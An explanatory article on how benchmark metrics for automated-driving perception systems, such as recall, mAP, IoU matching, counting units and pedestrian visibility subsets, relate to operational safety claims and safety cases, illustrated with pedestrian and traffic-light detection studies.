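# From Benchmark Accuracy to Operational Safety Claims for Perception Systems

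## Benchmark scores and safety claims

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of its surroundings. In a self-driving car, the sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and the description is typically a list of objects with their positions and speeds. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls this list the world model. The software that plans the car's path works from this list, so it does not account for a pedestrian who is missing from it.

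Engineers commonly measure perception systems with benchmarks, which score a system's output against human-labelled data. Regulators and road users need to know how often the system will fail in use, and how often such a failure will hurt someone. A benchmark score is relevant to both questions, but answering them from the score takes several steps of reasoning, and each step needs its own evidence.

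### From one image to a score

A detector is the component that finds objects in images. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) describes one for a car that has to stop at pedestrian crossings. A stereo camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, each 1280 by 960 pixels, and a neural network processes them. For each image, the detector outputs a set of detections. Each detection consists of a category such as "pedestrian", a rectangular box around the supposed object, and a confidence score, here between 0 and 1 (*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, 2021).

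To evaluate the detections, people draw boxes around the pedestrians in the same image. An evaluation program discards every detection that scores below a chosen confidence threshold, then pairs the rest with the human-drawn boxes, using a matching rule that usually requires a minimum overlap. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents, specifies that this filtering comes before any matching.

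Suppose that the labellers marked ten pedestrians and the detector output twelve boxes. Three boxes score below a threshold of 0.5 and drop out. Of the nine that remain, eight match a labelled pedestrian and one surrounds a litter bin. That makes eight hits (true positives), two misses (false negatives) and one false positive, a reported object that is not there. The two usual ratios follow:

- detection rate, or recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 8/10 = 80%
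- precision = hits / (hits + false positives) = 8/9, or about 89%

If one of the three discarded boxes, with a score of 0.41, correctly marked a real pedestrian, that pedestrian still counts as a miss. Both ratios also use the human labels as ground truth. If the labellers had overlooked an eleventh pedestrian whom the detector found, the correct detection would have counted as a false positive. Gauerhof and colleagues warn that manual labelling is prone to error and that drawing the boxes is particularly difficult.

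An image contains an arbitrary number of places where a detector correctly reports nothing, so nobody counts them. "Accuracy" in its everyday sense, the share of all answers that are right, therefore has no definite value for a detector.

*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.988 at a threshold of 0.62 for a detector of British mammals in wildlife-camera images. The developers chose that threshold because it best balanced recall and precision on their validation images. They suggest 0.75 to 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate false positives. At those higher thresholds, the detector would find fewer animals, or at best the same number.

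Many benchmarks instead report average precision, which summarises how well a detector maintains its precision as the threshold falls and it finds more of the objects. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines it as the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this area over all object classes, and some versions also average over stricter and looser matching rules.

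### What a score asserts and what a safety claim asserts

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled data with a fixed scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their systems on equal terms. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset are well-known driving examples. According to Hoss and colleagues, the provider of a public benchmark typically decides which scenes it contains, where the reference labels come from and which metrics apply. A new algorithm succeeds if it ranks above the earlier ones, and there is usually no pass mark for safety. Providers typically choose recordings for their variety of road users and don't specifically aim to capture dangerous situations. A score therefore shows only how a particular model performed on that labelled data under that scoring rule.

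A safety claim specifies the conditions of a system's future use and sets an upper limit on how often a harmful event will occur under those conditions. For the car at the crossing, the harmful event is that the car drives on while someone is crossing, and a manufacturer might claim that this will happen on fewer than one in N million approaches.

Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from SAE J3016, the standard taxonomy of driving automation. An ODD is the set of operating conditions the makers specifically designed the system for. These can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. In the crossing example, the ODD is United Kingdom roads in daylight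 and variable weather. Outside the ODD, the car has to fall back to a safe state or to manual driving.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which centres on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft regulation, a manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has defined its safety objectives, identified and mitigated the hazards, and validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope.

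An example from Gauerhof and colleagues shows how poorly a benchmark score can match a safety requirement. They start with a requirement on the whole car, "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", where Ego is the car. They put the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h at about 50 metres. (Braking alone takes about 25 metres at the deceleration they assume, which leaves the system roughly a second and a half to react.) The detector therefore has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. It may miss any one pedestrian in no more than 1 in 5 frames, which they justify by noting that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame. It must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

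They then trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from inside cars. Its log-average miss rate (a miss rate averaged over a range of false-positive levels) was 29.03% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels in the image.

The 29% and the permitted one in five measure different things, so the higher figure does not establish a failure. The 29% is an average over many thresholds for pedestrians pooled from many images. The requirement applies to one person across successive frames, at whatever threshold the car uses. Gauerhof and colleagues could not measure this because they lacked the necessary processing pipeline. The pedestrians in most of the JAAD images are also much closer to the car than the 50 metres at which the decision is made. The footage comes from North America and Eastern Europe, so it contains no pelican crossings, which are a British type with signals. It also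 contains no fog, although the ODD includes it. Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that a public dataset like JAAD is not sufficient for their safety requirements, though it is useful for exploring and refining them.

Engineers often move from a safety property to a standard metric informally. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) warns that the resulting ambiguity can cause severe safety problems. In its simple example, a pedestrian detection is safe if the predicted box completely contains the labelled one. The best detector of the time reached a mAP of 78.5% on COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday images, but the share of pedestrians it detects safely in this sense cannot be calculated from that figure. By the paper's reasoning, anyone relying on mAP to establish this property would need a perfect score.

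Standard scores also don't measure how the rest of the car responds to a perception error. Hoss and colleagues found one exception among the benchmark metrics, the Planning Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how perception errors affect the software that plans the car's motion. If the nuScenes detection challenge had used it instead of mAP as the main metric, the ranking of the entries would have been significantly different. The ranking might well change again with a different planner. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a higher mAP means a detector's errors do less harm.

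Benchmark scores can inform a safety argument. If a detector misses a third of nearby pedestrians in clear daylight, an assessor has learned something important about a car that relies on it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which proposes its own metric, therefore seems to go too far in claiming that existing metrics provide no information about the safety of an entire perception system. Under UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, a manufacturer who claims acceptable perception performance must support the claim with at least the false-negative and false-positive rates, according to the version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) says that safety assurance for automated driving already recognises that aggregate metrics are insufficient on their own.

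### Two claims and what they leave open

A supplier of camera software might advertise that its product "detects 96% of traffic lights at a confidence threshold of 0.5". A carmaker might write in the safety case for an automatic braking system that the system "detects 99.9% of visible pedestrians". Both claims are invented but familiar in form, and neither is precise enough to check. The first resembles a benchmark result, such as the wildlife detector's recall of 0.965 at a threshold of 0.62, while the second sounds more like a statement about performance on the road.

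| Open question | "Detects 96% of traffic lights at a confidence threshold of 0.5" | "Detects 99.9% of visible pedestrians" |
|---|---|---|
| Per what? | Per light in each image, or per light over the whole approach to a junction? | Per person in each image, or per person whom the car meets? |
| Which objects? | Do lights for other lanes count, or lights 200 metres away? Does the colour have to be right? | Who counts as visible, and who decides? |
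| Which threshold? | Does the car itself run at 0.5, and how many false positives come with that setting? | The claim names none. Which one did the testers use? |
| Which conditions? | Night, rain, low sun? Which countries' signals? | Which roads, what light, what weather, and in what proportions? |
| How sure? | How many lights did the testers try? | How many pedestrians, and how many of them did the detector miss? |
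| With what consequence? | Is a missed red light as bad as a missed green one? | Was the missed person on the pavement or in front of the car? |

The 99.9% claim can mean very different things even if only its unit is unclear. At 30 images a second, a pedestrian who stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 images. If the 99.9% holds per image, the detector misses the person in an average of 0.3 of the 300 images. Isolated misses last about a thirtieth of a second each, and later software may well bridge them. If the 99.9% holds per person, one pedestrian in a thousand could go undetected for the whole ten seconds.

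### Three meanings of "confidence"

The word "confidence" has three unrelated senses in safety claims about perception systems. It can mean an assessor's trust in a claim, the statistical level at which the claim is made, or the score a detector gives to a detection. An assessor can therefore have little trust in a claim made at the 95% confidence level about detections scored above 0.5.

The 0.5 refers to the detector's confidence score. A score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that nine in ten such detections are correct. Engineers can calibrate the scores by measuring how often detections with a given score are correct and rescaling the scores to match. Until someone has done this and checked the result on images like those the system will process, it is safest to treat the scores as a ranking.

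Suppose that a tester runs the detector on a sample of traffic lights and reports, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 94%. The 95% is a statistical confidence level, which describes the test method. When its assumptions hold, the method yields a true bound in at least 95% of tests. A larger sample generally allows a tighter bound but does not change the detector's scores. Raising the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changes which detections count, and therefore the rate that the tester is estimating, but it does not make the estimate more certain.

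The assessor's confidence is trust in an argument. Statistics can inform it, but no formula can produce it. A reader of a safety case may accept the arithmetic behind a bound and still not believe the conclusion, for example because the test images came from another country or because nobody checked the labels.

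## What counts as one detection

In the example of the ten pedestrians, the evaluation program counted eight hits. With a stricter matching rule, it might have counted six for the same detector and image. The program also counted each pedestrian once per image, which is one of several possible units. A detection rate is ambiguous unless both the matching rule and the unit are stated.

### When a box matches a person

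The usual matching rule compares areas. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(predicted ∩ labelled) / area(predicted ∪ labelled)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. The usual cut-off is 0.5. *Combining LiDAR Space Clustering and Convolutional Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2017) adopts it from PASCAL VOC, an older image-recognition challenge, and counts repeated detections of one person as false positives.

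Detections are normally matched to labels one-to-one. In the procedure that Hoss and colleagues describe, the program measures the distance between every detection and every label, rules out pairs that are too far apart, and picks the pairing with the smallest total distance. If the detector draws one box around two people walking side by side, at most one of them counts as found.

A predicted box can meet an IoU threshold of 0.5 while covering only half of a person. For example, if it is as tall as the labelled box but half as wide, and their left edges align, the IoU is exactly 0.5. The box counts as a detection, but planning software that relies on it would treat the person's right half as free space.

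One remedy is to enlarge every box before the planner receives it. *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) proves how much enlargement is enough. If every detection has an IoU of at least α, the worst case is the one just described, a box that covers a share α of the label's width and touches one side. Because enlargement keeps the box's centre fixed, half the box's width must grow from α/2 to α/2 + (1 − α) label widths to reach the far side of the person. The box must therefore become (2 − α)/α times as wide, which is 3 times at an IoU of 0.5 and about 1.2 times at 0.9. Real errors are often smaller than the worst case. In one illustration in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, a pedestrian's box needs 1.9 times its width.

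Tripling every box would make many streets impassable, but planners already keep some clearance around objects. Schuster and colleagues show that a clearance of X metres on each side of a box W metres wide reduces the required enlargement factor by 2X/W. With half a metre of clearance on each side, a half-metre-wide pedestrian box needs no enlargement, but a 1.8-metre-wide car box still needs a factor of about 2.4. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed maximum width for each type of object. It also covers only people the detector has found, since a missed pedestrian has no box to enlarge.

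Braking depends on distance, and overlap in a camera image is a poor guide to distance. Suppose a car with a single camera uses the height of the bounding box to estimate a person's distance. A box of the right width that covers only the upper half of the person has an IoU of 0.5 and counts as a detection. Because the box is half as tall as it should be, the car estimates that a person 50 metres away is 100 metres away, and it may start braking far too late.

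### A rule in metres

Many driving benchmarks use three-dimensional boxes and compare positions on the ground. *nuScenes* (2019) counts a match when the centres of the predicted and labelled objects are close enough, regardless of how much their boxes overlap. It uses this rule partly because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small position error can reduce the IoU to zero.

If two equal boxes seen from above are offset along their length, the IoU falls to 0.5 when the offset reaches a third of that length. That is 23 centimetres for a pedestrian's box 0.7 metres long and 1.5 metres for a car 4.5 metres long. The crossing requirement of Gauerhof and colleagues allows an error of 50 centimetres, so a detector that placed a pedestrian 40 centimetres off would meet the requirement but fail the overlap test, and the program would record both a miss and a false positive.

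Upganlawar (2026), in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, reports this problem from a contest in detecting road users with a roadside lidar. The detector found pedestrians, but its position errors were large relative to a pedestrian's size, so the boxes scored as false positives. Moving each pedestrian's box to the average position of the lidar points inside it raised the contest score from 0.647 to 0.669 without retraining. The final detector had a mAP of 44% when boxes had to overlap in three dimensions and 52% when they had to overlap only as seen from above.

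A rule in metres can also be too lenient. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), nuScenes computes average precision at cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, averages the results, and includes pedestrians only up to 40 metres from the car. Four metres can separate a person on the pavement from one in the car's lane. Only the 0.5-metre cut-off corresponds to the crossing requirement, and the 40-metre limit excludes pedestrians at 50 metres, the distance at which the car has to decide.

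*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) supplements this average with counts of hits, misses and false positives at a single setting, using a match distance of 2 metres and a minimum score of 0.3. These counts are easier to use in a safety argument than the average, provided that someone justifies the 2-metre limit.

Any fixed cut-off produces odd results near its edge. With a 2-metre rule, a pedestrian detected 2.1 metres from the true position counts as missed, although the car might well brake for the misplaced detection. Hoss and colleagues describe an alternative from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving. Under this alternative, a safety-critical miss occurs when a situation is dangerous according to the reference data but not according to the car's own list of objects. This covers an undetected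 person, a wrong position and a wrong category alike. At the time of their 2021 review, they knew of no practical demonstration on real data.

### Four units

A hypothetical test shows how much the unit of counting matters. Ten pedestrian dummies in different clothes stand beside a test track. A car drives past each one ten times at 60 km/h, which makes 100 encounters, where an encounter is one whole approach to one object. The testers label ten images a second over the last 100 metres, which gives 60 images per encounter and 6,000 in total. To stop comfortably, the car has to recognise a dummy from at least 50 metres away.

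The encounters turn out in three ways:

- In 60 encounters, the detector finds the dummy in 58 of the 60 images.
- In 35 encounters, it finds the dummy only in the last 24 images, when the car is within 40 metres.
- In 5 encounters, all with a dummy in a dark coat, it finds nothing. It does find the same dummy on the other five passes.

| Unit | The dummy counts as found if the detector marks it | Rate |
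|---|---|---|
| Per image | in that image | 4,320 of 6,000 = 72% |
| Per object | in at least one image on any pass | 10 of 10 = 100% |
| Per encounter | in at least one image on that pass | 95 of 100 = 95% |
| Per encounter, in time to act | in three successive images before the car is 50 metres away | 60 of 100 = 60% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise any of these rates. For automatic braking, the relevant rate is 60%, because in the other 40 encounters the car would have had to brake hard or would not have braked at all.

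The rate per image suits claims about the detector as a component. Developers can use it to compare two detectors, or to check that the next piece of software receives good enough input. It depends heavily on which images the testers label. If they had labelled only images from the last 40 metres, the rate for the same drives would have been between 90% and 95%. It also can't be converted directly into a rate per encounter, because the misses are concentrated in particular approaches.

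A rate per object suits claims about coverage, for example that a survey vehicle has found every traffic light in a town at least once. Every extra pass gives the vehicle another chance to detect each object, so the rate is a poor measure of performance on any single approach. The plain rate per encounter shows how often the car drives past someone without ever detecting them. Even that rate is lenient, since a single detection just before the car passes is enough.

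The appropriate unit for the hypothetical carmaker's claim that its braking system "detects 99.9% of visible pedestrians" is the encounter, which counts as a detection only if the system detects the pedestrian in time to act. This unit needs more definition than the others because testers have to specify a speed, a braking rate, the latest distance at which a detection is still useful, and how many detections the car needs before it responds.

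Some tracking benchmarks already count whole appearances. Hoss and colleagues mention a method that classes a road user as "mostly tracked" if the system follows them for more than 80% of the time and "mostly lost" if it follows them for less than 20%. In the invented test, 60 encounters would be mostly tracked and 5 mostly lost. The classification doesn't depend on when the gaps occur, so a pedestrian whom the system loses for one second out of ten counts as mostly tracked, even if the car should have started to brake in that second.

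### Finding, reading and assigning a traffic light

For a pedestrian, the system mainly has to determine whether someone is there and where. A traffic light requires three separate tasks: finding the housing, reading its colour and any arrow, and working out whether the signal applies to the car's own lane. A system that correctly reads a light as green can still send the car through a red one if the green light is for the turning lane next to it.

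A single detection rate can also hide which mistakes a system makes. Suppose two products each read 960 of 1,000 red lights correctly. In the remaining 40 cases, one detects no light, while the other detects no light in 20 and reports green in 20. Both suppliers can advertise 96%, but a red light read as green may send the car into crossing traffic. A useful report would give the number of red lights read as green separately.

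The harm from a missed traffic light depends on the car's other systems. If the car has a map that marks the light, it can stop when it doesn't detect one. Without such a map, the car cannot distinguish the junction from one with no light, and the miss may be as dangerous as a false green.

Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025), in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, built a system that handles the three tasks in separate steps. They first assembled a dataset of 33,044 images with 72,998 labelled lights, recorded by three cameras with different fields of view. The labels distinguish 25 combinations of colour and arrow. Labelling starts when a person can recognise the light's state, usually when the light is two to four pixels wide, which is at about 130 metres for the camera with the middle field of view. The team added rainy images and cases that their model had got wrong, so a score on this dataset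 is not an estimate of performance in ordinary driving.

The paper's best detector reached 72% mAP at an IoU of 0.5. The same type of detector, trained only on an earlier German dataset, reached 53% on the same test images.

The next step assigns each detection to a light on a detailed map. The software projects a line from the camera through the centre of the detected box and measures the distance from that line to each mapped light. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total distance and accepts pairs less than 2 metres apart. Matching each detection to the nearest light can fail if the car's estimated position is wrong, because all the projected lights shift sideways together. The map also records which lights always change together, and the planned route determines which of these groups applies to the car.

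Finally, the software decides the colour of each mapped light from up to nine recent detections, which it weights by confidence score and age. It halves the weight of any detection whose arrow disagrees with the map. It then chooses the state with the greatest total weight, so one wrong reading rarely changes the result. If the state of the relevant group is unknown, the car treats it as red.

Polley and colleagues tested the complete system in a real car, which drove itself through Karlsruhe for 230 minutes. The safety driver never had to override its decisions at traffic lights. In the first ten minutes, which the team labelled by hand, the system reported the correct state 99.33% of the time when the relevant light was within 120 metres. For comparison, they calculate that a gentle stop from 50 km/h takes 96 metres.

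The detector's 72% and the system's 99.33% are compatible because they measure different things. The 72% is an average over many thresholds and 25 classes, and it includes tiny, distant lights. The 99.33% covers only the nearest relevant group of lights and is measured after the software has combined several images and often several lights.

The remaining 0.67% came from delays after a light had changed. The system took an average of 184 milliseconds to register a change, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres. This delay is much less serious than a steady misreading. But 99.33% is a rate over time, not per junction, and ten minutes of city driving can include a few dozen junctions at most. A serious error at one junction in a thousand would probably not have appeared in this sample, or in the full 230 minutes.

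### A claim with a distance

Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, report "100% detection accuracy of the relevant traffic lights within 76 m". Their system is a runtime monitor, software that checks a car's decisions as it drives and can make it brake. Including the distance makes the claim much more useful, because a reader can work out whether the car has room to stop. Stopping within 76 metres from 50 km/h requires a mild deceleration of about 1.3 m/s².

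All the tests took place in AirSim, a driving simulator. The 100% figure comes from 27 runs, each at a different distance between 1 and 85 metres, and the monitor detected nothing beyond 76 metres. The simulator's limitations prevented tests in rain and fog. In a separate set of 100 runs on straight roads, at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car never broke the traffic-light rules. A manual control system replaced the self-driving software in these experiments.

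The 100% result for finding lights also excludes errors in assigning them. The monitor wrongly treated one or two signals for other lanes or directions as relevant at 20 to 25 metres, and three or four below 10 metres. Aniculaesei and Elhajji expect such errors to cause unnecessary interventions. A green signal for the next lane could conceivably cause something worse if the car's own light is red, so any safety claim that cites the 100% should also report the assignment errors.

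### Systems that output driving actions

Some newer driving systems do not produce a list of objects. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a single neural network that takes in camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions, often with an explanation in words. Without boxes to match against labels, a tester cannot calculate an IoU or a detection rate per image.

The claim then has to be about behaviour. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) outlines a safety case for SimLingo, a model of this kind that drives in the CARLA simulator. The analysis covers what could go wrong in nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and crossing a junction. Two of the resulting goals are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions from its user and carries out safe ones. For example, if a passenger tells the car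 to reverse while someone is standing behind it, the car should refuse.

They also want SimLingo to process camera information properly. This is the closest they come to a claim about perception, and it seems hard to test except through what the car does. The written explanations are weak evidence because a model might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian when something else caused it to slow down. Testers would have to show that the explanations match the causes before relying on them.

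Yu and colleagues focus on instructions and report no braking rate for pedestrians. A claim about braking might state that, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, the car stops for at least 99% of pedestrians who step into its path with four seconds' warning. Such a claim is based on encounters in which the car has time to act, and on whether it stops rather than whether it detects the pedestrian.

Testing such a claim requires a real car or a simulator that responds to the driving model's actions. Recorded images are not enough, because if the model brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the model's camera would see. With a separate perception system, engineers can replay one recording to many detectors, because a detector's output does not affect what the camera sees next.

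Testers should also repeat each run without the pedestrian. If the car still stops, perhaps because of a junction ahead, its stop in the original run is no evidence that it responded to the pedestrian. The repeated runs also show how often the car brakes for no reason, which replaces the false-positive count. When the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, the result does not show whether the model failed to register the person or did so but still produced the wrong action. A manufacturer can measure the failure rate without knowing the cause, but will find it harder to argue that a fix has worked or that the rate will hold on other roads.

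## Which pedestrians count as visible

In the claim that a braking system "detects 99.9% of visible pedestrians," the word "visible" determines which pedestrians are counted. Suppose a car meets 10,000 pedestrians during a test and its system misses 309 of them, a detection rate of 96.9%. The carmaker then applies a visibility condition, a rule that decides which people are visible enough to count. The rule excludes 1,000 people, including 300 of the 309 the system missed. The detection rate for the remaining 9,000 is 99.9%. Both rates are correct, but nobody can interpret the higher one without knowing who was excluded.

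### The CityPersons rule

Researchers who compare pedestrian detectors often use CityPersons, a set of 5,000 labelled street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, describe how the labels measure visibility. A labeller draws a line from the top of the pedestrian's head to the point between the feet, estimating the position of any part that is out of sight. Software expands the line into a full-body box, 0.41 times as wide as it is high. It then draws the tightest box around the pixels in which the person actually appears, and compares the two:

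visible share = area(visible box) / area(full-body box)

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists the subsets that researchers form from this ratio. In all of them, the full-body box must be at least 50 pixels high.

| Subset | Visible share |
|---|---|
| Reasonable | at least 0.65 |
| Bare | at least 0.90 |
| Partial | 0.65 to 0.90 |
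| Heavy (meaning heavily occluded) | below 0.65 |

Comparing boxes measures visibility only roughly. Someone standing behind a lamp post appears on both sides of it, so the visible box is as wide as the person and the share stays near 1. Someone crossing between two queueing cars, with a bonnet hiding their legs, has a share of about 0.5 and falls into the heavy subset. That share is the same whether the person is 8 or 80 metres away.

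The standard evaluation also excludes people who are not walking, running or standing. Cyclists and motorcyclists make up 10% of the labelled people, and seated people make up 5%. Whether a detector finds or misses them does not affect its score. Wheelchair users presumably belong to the seated group, so a claim based on this benchmark may not cover them at all.

Zhang and colleagues took the evaluation rules for CityPersons from Caltech, an older benchmark whose images come from a single city. The same rule selects a different mix of people in each benchmark. More than 60% of Caltech's pedestrians are fully visible, compared with fewer than 30% in CityPersons, so Caltech's reasonable subset consists mostly of people with nothing in front of them. In CityPersons, about 56% of people have occlusion patterns that roughly correspond to the reasonable subset, which leaves about 44% outside it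 before the height limit is applied.

KITTI uses labellers' judgement of occlusion rather than a measured visible share. Its "easy" pedestrians are fully visible and at least 40 pixels high, while its "moderate" and "hard" levels start at 25 pixels and include people who are partly occluded or difficult to see. An unobstructed pedestrian 30 pixels high counts at KITTI's moderate level but not in the reasonable subset of CityPersons.

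### Scores in different subsets

The usual CityPersons score is the log-average miss rate, the measure that Gauerhof and colleagues used on JAAD. Lower is better. These results, which Feifel and colleagues compiled when they wrote their paper in 2022, show how much the score depends on the subset:

| Detector | Reasonable | Bare | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (2018) | 9.2% | not given | 36.9% |
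| CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 7.3% | 49.3% |
| APD (2020) | 8.8% | 5.8% | 46.6% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 8.8% | 6.1% | 43.9% |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | not given | 32.6% |

APD, BGCNet and F2DNet score within 0.1 percentage points of one another on the reasonable subset but differ by up to 14 points on the heavy subset. Cascade R-CNN is slightly worse than APD on the reasonable subset but almost 10 points better on the heavy one. A carmaker choosing a detector by its score on the reasonable subset would see almost no difference between APD and F2DNet, although F2DNet is much better at finding partly hidden people.

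The gap persisted in later work. *F2DNet* (Khan, Munir and colleagues, 2022) reports that further training data lowered its detector's scores to 7.8% on the reasonable subset and 26.2% on the heavy one. HyperAI's leaderboard, *Pedestrian Detection On Citypersons*, lists LSFM, a detector introduced in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection* (Khan, 2023), at 8.5% and 31.9%. These scores are about three years old, so they are a poor guide to today's best detectors.

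Other datasets show the same pattern. F2DNet's miss rate rises from 6.1% to 28.2% on EuroCity Persons, a larger European dataset, and from 2.2% to 38.7% on Caltech. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) also reports that three early detectors ranked differently on EuroCity Persons for small or heavily occluded pedestrians than for the reasonable subset.

### Pedestrians within braking distance

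Neither the visible share nor the height limit identifies the people the car is about to hit. Feifel and colleagues show a CityPersons image in which the reasonable subset leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They propose grouping people differently, using segmentation, in which labellers assign every pixel to a class such as "person" or "car" and every person's pixels to a particular individual.

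For each pedestrian, their program calculates how much of the full-body box the person's own pixels fill. Even an unobstructed body leaves part of its box empty, so the program treats someone as possibly occluded only if this share is below 60%. It then checks what the other pixels in the box show. If they mostly belong to things such as cars, signs or plants, the person goes into a group for occlusion by the environment. A second group is for people behind other people, and a third is for people behind both. Everyone else counts as clearly visible, including people below 60% for whom the program found no sufficient cause of occlusion.

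The program then divides the clearly visible people into foreground and background. The foreground consists of those within the stopping distance of a car travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. Feifel and colleagues add up four distances:

- a safety margin of 2 m
- 4 m from the car's rear axle to its front
- braking: 8.33² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81) = 11.8 m, which they round up to 12 m
- travel during 0.4 seconds of processing: 8.33 × 0.4 = 3.3 m, which they round up to 4 m

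The total stopping distance is 22 metres, assuming a coefficient of friction between tyres and road of 0.3, a cautious value that suits a slippery surface. Based on the camera's calibration, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high at that distance, and this height is the boundary.

The boundary applies only at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres (2 + 4 + 33 + 6), and the same person at that distance is only about 93 pixels high. Many people in the background at 30 km/h might therefore belong in the foreground at 50 km/h.

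Pixel height is also an unreliable substitute for distance because people differ in height. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches 190 pixels only at about 14 metres, so the same child 18 metres ahead would count as background, even though the car needs 22 metres to stop. By the same proportion, the 50-pixel limit excludes a 1.7-metre adult beyond about 84 metres but a 1.1-metre child beyond about 54. Feifel and colleagues expect depth measurements to separate foreground from background better.

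Of the 1,617 clearly visible pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images, 348 were in the foreground and 1,269 in the background. Background pedestrians therefore dominate any score that pools the two groups. To test whether this matters, Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. The table gives the mean log-average miss rate for each design. For the last column, they set the false-positive levels using only "ghost detections", which are unrelated to any pedestrian, and ignored false positives close to real pedestrians.

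| Design | Reasonable subset | Foreground | Foreground, ghost detections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

BGC-HRNet-w32 has the lowest average in every column, but the order of the other three changes. FPN-ResNet-50 is last on the reasonable subset and second in the foreground. MDLA-UP-34 is second on the reasonable subset and last in the foreground when only ghost detections count. In the background, the four designs rank in the same order as on the reasonable subset.

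The new order is uncertain because several of the foreground 95% confidence intervals overlap. There is stronger evidence that a lead on the reasonable subset does not necessarily carry over to people nearby. The foreground group is also far too small to test a claim of 99.9%, since missing one person out of 348 already gives a miss rate of 0.29%.

The method would probably still exclude an important case from the foreground, someone stepping out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. That person would probably go into the group for occlusion by the environment, which isn't divided by distance and so also includes people behind hedges far down the road. A carmaker who reported only the foreground miss rate would leave out all 932 people in the three occlusion groups.

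### "If a human can see it"

A tester can also define visibility by what people recognise. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a requirement that software can check. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the system's answers either.

The study tested how much change people tolerate by altering photographs with eight effects, including frost, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. A formula based on perceived image quality gave each altered picture a visual-change score between 0 and 1, where 0 means the picture looks no worse than the original. About 2,000 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and answered whether it showed a car. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

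For each effect, the limit is the visual-change score at which participants do significantly worse than on the original pictures. It was 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for blur. Up to that limit, the system must be at least as accurate as it is on the originals. A second requirement, with its own limits, is that the system should give the same answer before and after the change. Testers can check this without labels, which is useful when they have many images and little time to label them.

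Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were small. For example, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, fell from 99.57% on original pictures to 99.07% on frosted ones within the human range.

The method has a clear advantage for a safety claim because the limits come from people who know nothing about the detector's results. But in the experiments, the classifiers only had to decide whether a picture contained a car. Locating a pedestrian in a street scene is a different task, which Hu and colleagues leave to future work. The limits also depend on the type of image. For a dataset of much lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84.

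A claim that uses this definition has to specify which human observer it refers to. A labeller can enlarge an image and study it for a minute, a participant in the experiment had a fifth of a second, and a driver sees the road instead of a picture. Benchmarks with human labels already apply a version of this condition without stating it, because a pedestrian whom no labeller notices is left out of the denominator.

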